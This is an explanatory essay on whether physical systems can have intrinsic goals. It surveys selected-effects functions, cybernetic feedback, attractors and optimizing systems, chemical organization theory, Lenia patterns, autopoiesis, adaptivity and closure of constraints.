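# Intrinsic goals in dynamical systems: self-maintenance, viability and the meaning of information

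## What would it mean for a system to have a goal of its own?

An intrinsic goal is one that a system has because of its own organisation or dynamics, not because a designer, user or observer assigned it. Most goals that people attribute to physical things are assigned. For example, whoever aims a missile chooses its target. But since the mid-twentieth century, researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), theoretical biology, philosophy and statistical physics have argued that some systems have intrinsic goals. The usual candidates are living things, which must keep acting to continue existing. If these researchers are right, their argument would help justify much of what biologists say about purposes. It might also explain how a signal can mean something to the system that receives it, and not only to a scientist observing that system.

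A goal brings with it a norm, a standard by which activity can succeed or fail. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room drops below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. A bacterium swims toward sugar, sensing how the concentration changes along its path. A physicist could describe both of these, and a stone lying in a field, without using the word "goal". Yet most people would agree that the thermostat has failed if the room freezes, and that the bacterium has failed if it swims the wrong way, while the stone seems unable to fail at anything. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) draws the same contrast with a planet, arguing that a bacterium may fail to climb a sugar gradient but that it makes little sense to accuse a planet of failing to follow its orbit. An account of where a goal comes from therefore also has to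 explain where its standard comes from.

### Assignment, selection and present organisation

A thermostat's goal comes from whoever set it to 20 degrees. Barandiaran and Egbert similarly say that whether a robot, car or coffee machine is broken depends on the designer's specifications or the user's intentions. The same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. For example, a thermostat stuck in the "on" position is useless in a bedroom but might work well in a sauna.

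An observer can also assign a goal to something that nobody designed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, point out that work in economics, game theory and statistics often starts this way. The theorist assumes that a system maximises utility or minimises prediction error, then counts information as meaningful if it helps the system do so. Tomorrow's share prices are meaningful to a trader by this standard. The method is useful, but it measures what information means to the scientist who assigned the goal. It also places no limit on what can have a goal, since an observer could stipulate that a stone's goal is to stay where it is.

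Nobody chose sugar as the bacterium's goal. A popular answer is that the goal came from natural selection rather than a designer. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives the best-known version of this answer. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and if it exists because they did it. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped to spread the genes for hearts, so pumping is what hearts are for. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function, because the noise did nothing to spread the genes.

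The main strength of this selected-effects view is that it allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its ancestry has not changed. If function depended only on what a thing can do now, the diseased heart would seem to have lost its function, and we could not call it malfunctioning. Any rival account also has to allow for malfunction.

Philosophers have applied the same idea to meaning, and their stock example is a frog that snaps out its tongue when a small black spot moves across its visual field. In the past such spots were often flies, and eating flies was good for frogs, so on this account the spot signifies a fly and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. But philosophers disagree about what the frog's inner state represents. Millikan reads it as "frog food", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological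 Theories of Mental Content*, while others favour "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". On the last reading, the frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Asking which property mattered causally in evolution does not help much, because frogs got fed by detecting small dark things, so the detecting and the feeding both contributed. Particular versions of the theory have ways of choosing between the readings, but history alone does not obviously fix a single standard for what counts as a mistake.

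A function is also not quite the same as a goal. Okasha (2022) notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a stag's antlers have a function, though it would be odd to ask what their goal is. Even a behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day in response to light, and one might say that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. But selection probably favoured the habit because of something that goes along with light, such as safety from predators.

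The remaining option is to look at how the bacterium works now. Whatever its ancestors did, this bacterium will fall apart if it does not take in energy, and swimming toward sugar helps keep it going. Self-maintenance is activity that helps produce the conditions for a system's own continued existence. On what Barandiaran and Egbert call the organisational approach, the standard of success comes from how the organism maintains itself now. They accept that selection happened but reverse the order of explanation, holding that selection favoured a trait because the trait already served the organism. Mossio and colleagues (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, hope to show that what a part does in a self-maintaining system both helps to explain why the part is still there, which is the explanation Millikan sought in history, and supplies the norm for judging the part's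 activity.

### Why look past history?

One of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objections to the selected-effects view is that it covers only systems that undergo natural selection. It is unclear how to apply it to a non-living system, a protocell (a simple chemical compartment that resembles a cell), or an organism designed in a laboratory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a theory that considers only a system's dynamics in its environment, regardless of the system's origin.

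The protocell seems to be the stronger of these examples, because the first protocell had no engineer and no ancestors, yet it could still hold together or fall apart. Millikan's definition does cover the synthetic organism, since it extends to artefacts, whose functions derive from their makers' purposes. But the organism's goal would then come from its engineer, as the thermostat's does.

Millikan herself raises a stranger case, in which scattered molecules happen to converge into an exact double of you. On her definition, the double's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either. Many people find this hard to believe. She replies that the double is like fool's gold, which resembles gold without being gold. Present organisation is an excellent sign of purpose, because nothing remotely so complex has ever come about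 without the right sort of history. But it is not what purpose consists in, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity and not what makes something an acid.

The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a similar verdict with an example about a car, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A storm in a junkyard throws together a replica of his old Toyota, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" does not move with the fuel. The gauge is not broken, he argued, because nobody designed it to do anything. This seems right about the gauge, but it is less persuasive about the double. The car will sit in the junkyard just as long whether or not the needle moves, whereas the double will die within minutes if its heart stops. Defenders of the organisational approach want to build on this difference, which is present in the two objects as they are now. It is a further question whether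 dying is a failure or merely something that happens.

People may also be seeing goals that are not there. Okasha cites psychological evidence that humans are inclined from an early age to find purpose where none exists. He also observes that the processes biologists have called goal-directed, from a tadpole's development to a salmon's journey home, work in very different ways. He thinks we can defend such goals as objective only if the processes share some internal mechanism, and his best candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint. The organisational approach does not require such a state. A bacterium could depend on sugar without containing anything that represents the state of having it.

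### From Kant to Jonas

Defenders of the organisational approach usually trace it to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant asked how an organism could be a "natural purpose", something both purposive and natural. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* (Cuciniello, 2025) sets out two requirements. The first is that the parts must depend on their relation to the whole. A watch also meets this requirement, since its wheels are shaped to fit a plan, but that plan is in the watchmaker's mind, so the watch's purpose lies outside it. The second is that the parts must produce and sustain one another without a maker. Kant's example was a tree, which turns nutrients into its own material and whose parts depend on one another for their preservation. He called such a thing "both cause and effect of itself", in the translation that *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) uses.

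Kant thought that human beings cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but he took this to reflect the limits of human understanding and did not conclude that nature really contains purposes. He wrote that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, describes this position as awkward because we have to carry on as if purposes were real without being able to say why. Modern organisational authors drop Kant's reservation and treat purposes as real. On Cuciniello's reading, they can do so because they keep the idea that parts produce one another but give up the idea that a plan of the whole must come first.

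Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher writing in the second half of the twentieth century, based his account of intrinsic goals on metabolism. Matter passes through an organism all the time, and the organism stays the same individual only because of this exchange. If the exchange stopped and the organism became identical to the matter it currently contains, it would be dead. Organisms are therefore, in a phrase that Weber and Varela quote, "things whose existence is their own achievement". Unlike a stone, which persists by inertia, an organism persists because it keeps doing something, and Jonas concluded, in a passage that Barandiaran and Egbert reproduce, that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." Later authors call such a system precarious, meaning that it is liable to cease to exist unless it does something or conditions change.

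Part of Jonas's case is hard to turn into science. He held that we recognise purpose in a bacterium because we are alive and know from our own experience what it is to want to continue living. Weber and Varela embrace this, but anyone who shares Okasha's worry will see it as a description of the very bias that misleads people. Barandiaran and Egbert find the arguments inspiring but say that notions like "identity", "need" and "precariousness" require far more work before anyone can model them. To do that work, researchers have borrowed from the mathematics of dynamical systems, probability and causation.

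### The mathematical tools

A *state space* is the set of all conditions a system could be in. If a bacterium lives in a narrow tube with eight compartments and only its position matters, its state space has eight members. If we also count whether it is well fed or starving, there are sixteen.

The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes over time, and a state space with such a rule is a dynamical system. The rule may be deterministic or random. Suppose the sugar is at the right-hand end, and each second the bacterium moves one compartment right with probability 3/4 or left with probability 1/4 (ignoring what happens at the ends). The rule for a stone is that it stays in whatever compartment it is in.

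A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to each state. If the bacterium starts in compartment 4, the distribution one second later assigns 3/4 to compartment 5, 1/4 to compartment 3 and zero to the rest. With a thousand such tubes, we would expect about 750 of the bacteria to be in compartment 5.

*Entropy* measures how widely a distribution spreads over the states. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined it for a system X with states x as

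H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the states and a state with probability zero adds nothing. The unit is the bit. If the bacterium is equally likely to be in any of the eight compartments, the entropy is 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. If its position is certain, the entropy is zero. The distribution in the last paragraph has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Low entropy means that the probability sits on a few states, which is why some physicists use it as a rough indicator that an organism is still intact.

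*Mutual information* measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X is in state x while Y is in state y, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and places a second coin beside it with the same face up. Each coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because only two combinations occur, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the second coin shows the wrong face one time in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits, and for two separate tosses it is zero.

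Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this kind of quantity syntactic information, which measures correlation whether or not it is useful. Syntactic information is very common. For example, a stone that warms up in the sun carries syntactic information about the weather.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two things affects the other. Finding that out requires an *intervention*, which means changing one part of a system from outside and seeing what happens elsewhere. In the example of the coin and its perfect copy, someone who observes that the copy shows heads can be certain that the original does too. Someone who intervenes by setting the copy to heads learns nothing about the original, which is still heads with probability 1/2. Intervening on the original before it is copied does change the copy.

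The same test applies to survival. If an experimenter made the bacterium's direction of travel independent of the sugar's location, the bacterium would presumably starve more often. Cutting the link between the stone's temperature and the weather would hardly affect how long the stone lasted. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use such interventions to define semantic information as the part of the correlation between a system and its environment that the system needs to keep existing.

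The claim is that some physical systems have at least one goal, to continue existing, that doesn't have to come from a designer, an observer or a history of selection. On this view, the standard for whether such a system succeeds or fails at this goal comes from the way its own present activity keeps it in existence.

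## Is a stable end state already a goal?

The simplest account defines a goal, without mentioning survival, as whatever state a system settles into and returns to after a disturbance. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) states that "the end state itself is the goal". This account appeals to anyone looking for goals that nobody assigned, because we can test for them by disturbing a system, without knowing who made it or what its ancestors did. The obvious worry is that a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when pushed up the side, and hardly anybody thinks the ball has a goal.

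### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the idea its modern form. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between the current state and a target.

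The 1943 essay considers only how an object's outputs relate to its inputs and deliberately ignores what is inside the object. Behaviour is "active" if the object supplies the energy for it, and "passive" if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which means a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way but not toward any final condition.

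The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the size of the remaining error controls the correction. If the ship is ten degrees to the left, the torpedo turns left, and it turns less as the angle shrinks. Its course depends on signals it is already receiving, which answers the old objection that a goal lies in the future and so cannot cause anything now. If each correction overshoots by more than the last, the swings grow until the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

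Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful", meaning only that the error correction happens inside the machine. The torpedo's target still comes from whoever fires it, so it is not an intrinsic goal in the sense that matters for a bacterium. They also conceded that their definition of purposeful behavior, as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, is vague. Later authors tried to replace it with criteria that anyone could check.

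### One end from many starts

The usual marks of a goal-directed system are equifinality (it reaches the same end from many starting points), plasticity (it can get there by different routes) and persistence (it adjusts when something pushes it off course). In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau takes the last two from the philosopher Ernest Nagel and illustrates them with the water in a mammal's blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and its muscles adjust how fast they release it, and the concentration returns to about 90 per cent.

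All of these marks follow from one idea in the mathematics of dynamical systems. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, that a system moves toward from a surrounding range of starting points, called the attractor's *basin*. Equifinality means that the basin contains many states, and plasticity means that many paths run through it. Persistence follows because a disturbance that leaves the system in the basin only gives it a new starting point, from which it moves toward the same attractor. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the basin, it goes somewhere else.

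The bottom of a bowl is also an attractor. A ball reaches it from any point on the side, by many routes, and after any push too weak to send it over the rim. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the "equilibrium problem". Nagel tried to solve it by adding a complexity condition, that independent variables must govern the system's behaviour. Bedau replies with more complicated pendulums, which meet such conditions but seem no closer to having a goal. In the first, the weight hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so two independent variables affect the swing. If we require two independent restoring forces, he makes the weight out of steel and puts a magnet underneath. If we require the causal links to be indirect, he powers the magnet from a distant waterfall and lets the temperature depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

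The other option is to accept that the ball has a goal. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a broad basin toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something perturbs it. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.414. His definition treats what does the optimizing and what is being optimized as one system, so it also covers a tree, which keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch even though no part of it is optimizing the rest.

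Flint's definition counts the ball in a valley as having a goal, though only weakly, without also letting in nearly everything, which Nagel feared would make the word "goal" useless. It excludes a satellite, because a satellite nudged into a new orbit does not return to the old one. It excludes billiard balls, because moving one mid-game changes where they come to rest. It also excludes a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but does not move from a wide range of states into a narrow one. The ball counts only weakly because it would never reach the bottom if it were turned into a cube or if a barrier blocked its way. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. For Flint, the ball alone and the ball with the robot differ only in how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb.

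This is a reasonable way to define optimisation, but it is less convincing as an account of goals. A deeper bowl holds its ball against harder knocks, but nobody would say that this gives the ball more of a goal. Dovetail, a research group that builds on the idea of optimizing systems, reports in *Defining optimization* that the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The group also treats agents as a special kind of optimisation process, because it thinks that agents are "trying" to bring changes about and a ball rolling into a valley is not. This restores the distinction that Flint's scale of robustness had removed.

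### Does the far-from-equilibrium condition help?

Heylighen (2023), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, also interprets a goal as an attractor, but adds a condition from physics that the attractor must be *far from equilibrium*. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium and stays there without any supply of energy or matter. A candle flame keeps its shape only while wax and oxygen flow into it. In *Goal-directedness*, an earlier entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn explain that this difference matters because a stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, while a goal-directed system has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise last, such as the warmth of a heated room in winter. The condition resembles the 1943 distinction between active and passive behaviour, which would also have ruled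 out the ball because it gets its energy from whoever pushes it.

Heylighen also has a theory of where such attractors come from, which uses networks of chemical reactions. The formal tool is *Chemical organization theory*, which Peter Dittrich and Pietro Speroni di Fenizio introduced. They call a set of chemical species an *organization* if it meets two requirements. It must be closed, meaning that the reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set. If a and b react to make c, then a and b alone are not closed. It must also be self-maintaining, meaning that all of its reactions can run at once, at some set of rates, without any member's quantity going down. In symbols, there must be rates **v**, positive for every reaction the set can trigger, such that

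**Sv** ≥ 0

where the matrix **S** records how much of each species each reaction makes or uses up.

Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, describe a small network that is not self-maintaining even though it produces each of its species. One reaction turns two units of a into one unit of b, and the other turns one unit of b into one unit of a. Every round trip therefore turns two units of a into one, so the network is depleted whatever the reaction rates.

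A theorem links organizations to fixed points, which are states where no concentration is changing. The species present at a fixed point always form an organization, because production must cover the consumption of every species present and the reactions cannot be making anything new. Busseniers and colleagues take this as a link between goals and self-maintenance, since the species present in any resting state the network can return to must keep one another supplied.

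However, the theorem runs in only one direction. Veloz and Bassi (2026), in *Synergy and Complementarity*, point out that an organization need not contain an attractor. One of the networks that Busseniers and colleagues discuss shows how this can happen. A species a copies itself with the help of a catalyst c, and also decays, so that

da/dt = (k₁c − k₂)a

where k₁ and k₂ set the speeds of copying and decay. Together a and c form an organization, because copying can keep up with decay. But if there is slightly too little of the catalyst, a dies out. If there is slightly too much, a grows without limit. At exactly the right amount, a stays wherever the last disturbance left it. Nothing here pulls the system back, so a network can be self-maintaining in the formal sense and have no goal in Heylighen's.

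His proposal about origins therefore needs evidence that networks tend to produce organizations that can recover from disturbances. His research group in Brussels has some evidence from simulations. According to the Center Leo Apostel's *A Research Story*, organizations appear spontaneously in these simulations once a network is large and complex enough, and those with larger basins are more resilient. But the group does not yet know under what conditions large basins arise, or how large a basin has to be. It also seems undecided about which organizations count as goal-directed. *A Research Story* reserves the term for resilient organizations and excludes convection cells, the rolling currents in a heated liquid, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. But the project's summary, *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, describes all organizations as "goal-directed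 at self-maintenance" from the moment they exist.

Is there a good reason, then, to exclude the ball? Consider the simplest network that Busseniers and colleagues discuss. A species a flows in at a constant rate k₁ and disappears at a rate proportional to how much of it there is:

da/dt = k₁ − k₂a

A leaking bucket under a running tap behaves in roughly this way. Suppose that the tap adds 10 litres a minute and that water leaks out at a rate of half the current contents per minute. The bucket settles at k₁/k₂ = 20 litres. Pour in another 10 and it loses 15 litres a minute while gaining 10, so the level falls back. Scoop out 10 and the level rises again. If we write y for the distance from the resting level, the equation becomes

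dy/dt = −k₂y

A ball in a rounded bowl full of thick oil obeys the same equation, with y as its distance from the bottom, so the attractor alone doesn't distinguish the ball from the bucket. The ball needs no inflow to stay at the bottom, but the bucket will empty if someone turns off the tap.

The difference between a system at equilibrium and one far from it is physical, and it is close to the one Jonas drew between a stone and an organism. Every organism, left to itself, ends up dead and decomposed, from any starting point and by many routes. If that behaviour were enough to define a goal, decomposition would be an organism's most robust goal. The far-from-equilibrium condition rules out decomposition as a goal. For both reasons, the condition seems to be more than a stipulation.

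But the condition is too broad. Busseniers and colleagues say that the bucket's resting level "can be seen as a goal", but few people would say that. The bucket also recovers from any change in its level, so it is not fragile like a convection cell. The vortex in a draining bath needs a constant supply of water, but Bedau similarly denies that the water is good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. Cool and colleagues quote Heylighen as saying that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". If intuition is the test, the bucket is not goal-directed either.

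### Moving patterns in Lenia

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, quote that passage because they think the condition also shuts out systems that deserve to be let in. Their example is Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton. It consists of a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a rule for updating them all at once. Each cell takes a weighted average of the values around it, and a growth function G turns that average U into an increase or a decrease:

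new value = old value + Δt · G(U)

Here Δt is the size of the time step, and the program clips values to the range 0 to 1. Under some versions of the rule, certain blobs of active cells hold together and glide across the grid. The researchers call these patterns "creatures" and tested four of them.

They disturbed the patterns by hiding information. They marked some regions of the grid as occluded, so nearby cells had to compute their averages from only the visible part of their neighbourhood. If half of a cell's neighbourhood was hidden, the visible half counted double. The occluded regions did not physically block the patterns. They ran each pattern for 2,000 steps from the middle of ten different layouts, starting in each of 360 directions.

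Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the occluded regions. Orbium, the best survivor, travelled straight until the neighbourhoods of its active cells began to overlap a hidden region, then curved away, more sharply as it got closer. Another often slid along the edge of the region. The third sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape and came out travelling the other way. The fourth usually died soon after meeting an occlusion. Nothing in the rule detects or represents danger, even though "agnosiophobia" means fear of the unknown.

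To find out how the turning works, the researchers then placed a permanent 3-by-3 occlusion at every active cell of each pattern, one cell at a time. An occlusion on the right flank generally made the pattern turn left, and vice versa. The largest turns came from occlusions next to the spots where an occlusion killed the pattern or left it unable to recover. Large turns happened only after slow recoveries in which the pattern became badly distorted.

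Cool and colleagues explain this with attractors. A pattern's shape is an attractor, but the pattern can head in any direction, because the rule works the same way in all of them. A disturbance near the edge of the basin sends the pattern on a long route back to its usual shape, and it may end up with a different heading. They call this "partial equifinality", because the pattern recovers its shape but not necessarily its heading. The explanation shows that avoiding a hazard can be a by-product of recovering from it, but it does not explain why the pattern turns *away* from the hazard. The researchers say that the direction of the turn is a property of each pattern and could have been otherwise.

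They suggest that the pattern's goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern. Lenia is a difficult case for Heylighen because it has many of the classic marks of goal-directedness but no energy variable. We cannot say whether Orbium is far from equilibrium, because the rule contains nothing that could run out. Heylighen could answer that Lenia only simulates a goal-directed system, much as a simulated fire is not hot. That would be consistent, but it would mean that two systems could respond identically to every disturbance while only one of them had a goal. Cool and colleagues would prefer to place balls, Lenia patterns and organisms on one scale according to the geometry of their attractors, though they leave open whether geometry alone is enough to do this. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a variant that conserves the total amount of activity on the grid, gives patterns something like a limited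 resource, but this does not make them depend on a flow of energy.

The evidence is limited to four patterns, which the researchers chose because they were stable, and one kind of disturbance. The stability may also come partly from the simulation. According to *Continuous Game of Life* (2026), Lenia's gliding patterns tend to destabilise and vanish as the time step shrinks toward zero. If the pattern's goal is to persist, it is odd that its persistence depends on the time step a programmer chooses.

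### Compensation without success

Attractors explain compensation. Orbium recovers from many hidden regions, although nobody designed it to cope with them and it has no ancestors that met them. An organism might likewise compensate for a disturbance that is new to its species, without foresight or any internal representation of the state it is heading towards.

Attractors don't explain why reaching one end state should count as success. An empty Lenia grid is also an attractor, since it stays empty and many damaged patterns end up there. The researchers score a return to the original shape as "recovered" and an empty grid as "dead", which is natural, but the update rule applies to both in the same way. In the physical world, Heylighen's condition would at least separate the living state from the decomposed one, but nothing in Lenia's dynamics separates "recovered" from "dead".

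Malfunction is also a problem for the simple account. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees develops a fault and holds the room at 12, the room now returns to 12 after every disturbance. On the simple account, the thermostat's goal has become 12 and it is working perfectly. Bedau makes the general objection that a defective system would be directed at the wrong goal, because it persistently returns to the wrong state. To say that the thermostat is failing, we need a standard that does not change when the attractor does.

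We also cannot tell from an attractor whether a goal is intrinsic. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) describes cellular automata that repair themselves by returning to an attracting state. Researchers chose the target shape and trained the automata to grow it, so the goal is as much assigned as the thermostat's.

Bedau's own explanation is that the ball lacks value, since its return to the bottom is not good for anyone or anything. If the same ball and bowl served as an organ of balance inside an animal, the ball's return would have a purpose, although it would roll exactly as before. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's behaviour. On their account, the organism can make errors because the way it maintains itself sets norms for that behaviour. Deacon and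 García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, argue that self-organising processes tend to undermine themselves when they run alone, but that linked processes can restrain one another, each producing the conditions the other needs. The bucket lacks this mutual dependence, because the water in it does nothing to keep the tap running.

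## How can self-maintenance set a standard of success?

Defenders of the organisational approach try to derive a standard of success from what a system needs to exist. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) say that the goal states of a self-maintaining system are the stable states in which it can exist. This rules out decomposition as a goal, because a decomposed organism no longer exists. They also derive a norm from these conditions of existence, since the system "must" behave in certain ways or it would cease to exist.

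That "must" needs some defence. A stone will also cease to exist if someone crushes it, but this gives the stone no standard to meet. The supposed difference, which Jonas drew, is that an organism exists partly because of what it does. Since the 1970s, theorists have tried to say exactly what kind of dependence on its own activity matters.

### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making", to describe the organisation of a living cell. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components which continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space. In a bacterium, enzymes make the fatty molecules that form the cell's membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials together, so the reactions that make more enzymes and membrane can continue. A car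 factory also produces components, but it is not autopoietic because it makes cars rather than another factory.

Maturana and Varela did not think this gave organisms purposes, and originally described living systems as purposeless machines. Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 essay with Andreas Weber, he argued that a system that makes itself also gives value to its surroundings. Sugar, for instance, is food for a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism can use it, not because of sugar's chemical structure alone.

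### From all-or-nothing to better and worse

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on cognitive science and artificial life, objected in 2005 that autopoiesis is all-or-nothing. If one bacterium is surrounded by sugar and another is ten minutes from starvation, both are still producing their own components. Both are therefore autopoietic, and nothing in the definition makes the second one worse off. They differ under the definition only once the second bacterium dies, and by then no system is left to be worse off. Adding that autopoietic systems are often robust doesn't solve the problem, because a robust system may survive disturbances without responding to them, as a thick wall survives a storm.

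Di Paolo's remedy was to add a second condition, *adaptivity*. A system's viability set is the set of states in which it still exists or can maintain itself. An adaptive system can, at least sometimes, tell whether it is moving toward or away from the edge of this set, and it acts to slow or reverse movement toward the edge. Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy store reaches zero. One bacterium has 6 units left and is losing 1 a minute, while another has 4 and is gaining. The first has more energy but will die in six minutes unless something changes. If it is adaptive, it responds to the loss while it still has energy to spare, perhaps by changing how it swims.

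This gives an organism a graded standard, because it can do better or worse long before it dies. It also allows for mistakes. The organism's metabolism determines where the edge of the viability set lies, but its sensors and responses determine which way it moves, so it may move toward the edge instead of away from it. However, self-production alone is no longer enough, because a cell that made all its own parts but could not respond to a worsening situation would have only the all-or-nothing standard.

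### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, raise a different objection, that autopoiesis does not define clearly enough what has to depend on what. They agree that it captures something distinctive about organisms. The parts of a cell would soon disintegrate if someone took the cell apart, unlike the parts of a computer. But circular processes are common in nature. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, and each stage leads to the next, yet few people would say that the water cycle maintains itself as a cell does.

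The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had tried to identify the right kind of circle by separating two sorts of cause. If something turns A into B, which he wrote as

f : A → B

then A is the "material cause" of B, and f, whatever carries out the change, is the "efficient cause". In a cell, A might be a raw material and f an enzyme. Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that the system itself produces all the efficient causes within it. The raw materials can still come from outside. Montévil and Mossio accept the general idea but find it too abstract, because it can be hard to tell what the efficient causes in a real cell are.

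They replace efficient causes with *constraints*. C is a constraint on a process A → B, over a given period, if C changes how the process goes and the process leaves C unchanged over that period. For example, a sloping board constrains a ball that rolls down it. The board changes the ball's path, and one roll has no noticeable effect on the board. But the rolling does nothing to keep the board in existence, so the system does not maintain this constraint.

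A cell does maintain its constraints. Here is a simplified example with three of them:

- An enzyme helps to turn raw materials into the fatty molecules of the membrane. It comes out of each reaction unchanged, but over hours or days enzymes break down, and the cell has to replace them.
- Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, link amino acids together into new copies of the enzyme. They also survive each round of work but eventually wear out.
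- The membrane holds the cell's contents together. Without it, the ingredients for new ribosomes would drift away. The membrane itself needs a supply of new fatty molecules, which the enzyme helps to make.

The enzyme depends on the ribosomes, the ribosomes on the membrane, and the membrane on the enzyme. This is *closure of constraints*, in which each constraint in the set depends on at least one other and at least one other depends on it. Time scales are essential to the definition. The enzyme counts as a constraint over a single reaction because it does not change, but over a longer period the other constraints help to maintain it. The water cycle does not have this structure because the rain does not rebuild the hills that direct it back to the sea.

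Closure also offers an account of what the parts of an organism are for. In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. On the selected-effects view, this loop spans many generations, whereas Mossio and his colleagues locate it within a single life. For example, your heart is still there because it pumps blood, and some of that blood feeds the heart.

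This works less well for the enzyme. Any particular enzyme molecule existed before it did any work, so its presence must be explained by the work of earlier copies in the same cell, not by its own. The organisational account therefore seems to need a little history too, but hours rather than millions of years. On this account, the heart of Millikan's accidental double would have a function almost at once.

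Malfunction is harder to explain. Cristian Saborido, Álvaro Moreno and Mossio have proposed that a part malfunctions if it still helps to keep the organism going but does not respond properly to the organism's regulation. A heart malfunctions in this sense if it pumps steadily but doesn't speed up when its owner runs. But a heart that has stopped no longer helps to keep the organism going, so it apparently would not count as malfunctioning. This is the case the selected-effects view handles most easily.

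### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also seems to maintain itself. Its heat vaporises wax and keeps the vapour hot enough to burn. The heat also makes the air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries away the waste gases. Without these effects, the flame would go out. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues accepted that flames and hurricanes have closure, which is supposed to ground goals and norms. They used "closure" more loosely than Montévil and Mossio later did, for any circular dependence between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that make it up.

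Mossio and colleagues deny that the components of a flame have functions. They argue that for its components to have functions, a system must produce distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways, which they call "organisational differentiation". A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but in their view these all help produce a single pattern.

The flame does not obviously fail this test, since keeping the vapour hot, melting wax and drawing in air look like different contributions. Mossio and colleagues could reply that a single pattern makes all these contributions, whereas a cell makes its enzymes and its membrane as separate structures. But someone who described the flame in more detail might distinguish the burning zone, the rising column of air and the pool of melted wax, which would make the flame look more differentiated.

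Closure of constraints gives a simpler reason to exclude flames. If a flame is a single constraint that helps to maintain itself, it isn't part of a set of constraints that maintain one another. Mossio and Leonardo Bich used this stricter definition in 2017 but still considered self-organising physical systems a controversial case. López-Díaz and Gershenson are firmer in *A Matter of Time* (2026), where they say that flames and vortices are not autonomous because they do not produce and repair the constraints that sustain them, such as a flame's wick.

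Flames also have only one way to keep themselves going. As its wax runs low, a candle flame burns as before until it goes out, whereas a bacterium short of food changes what it does. So even if a flame has a standard of success, it is the all-or-nothing standard that Di Paolo found inadequate.
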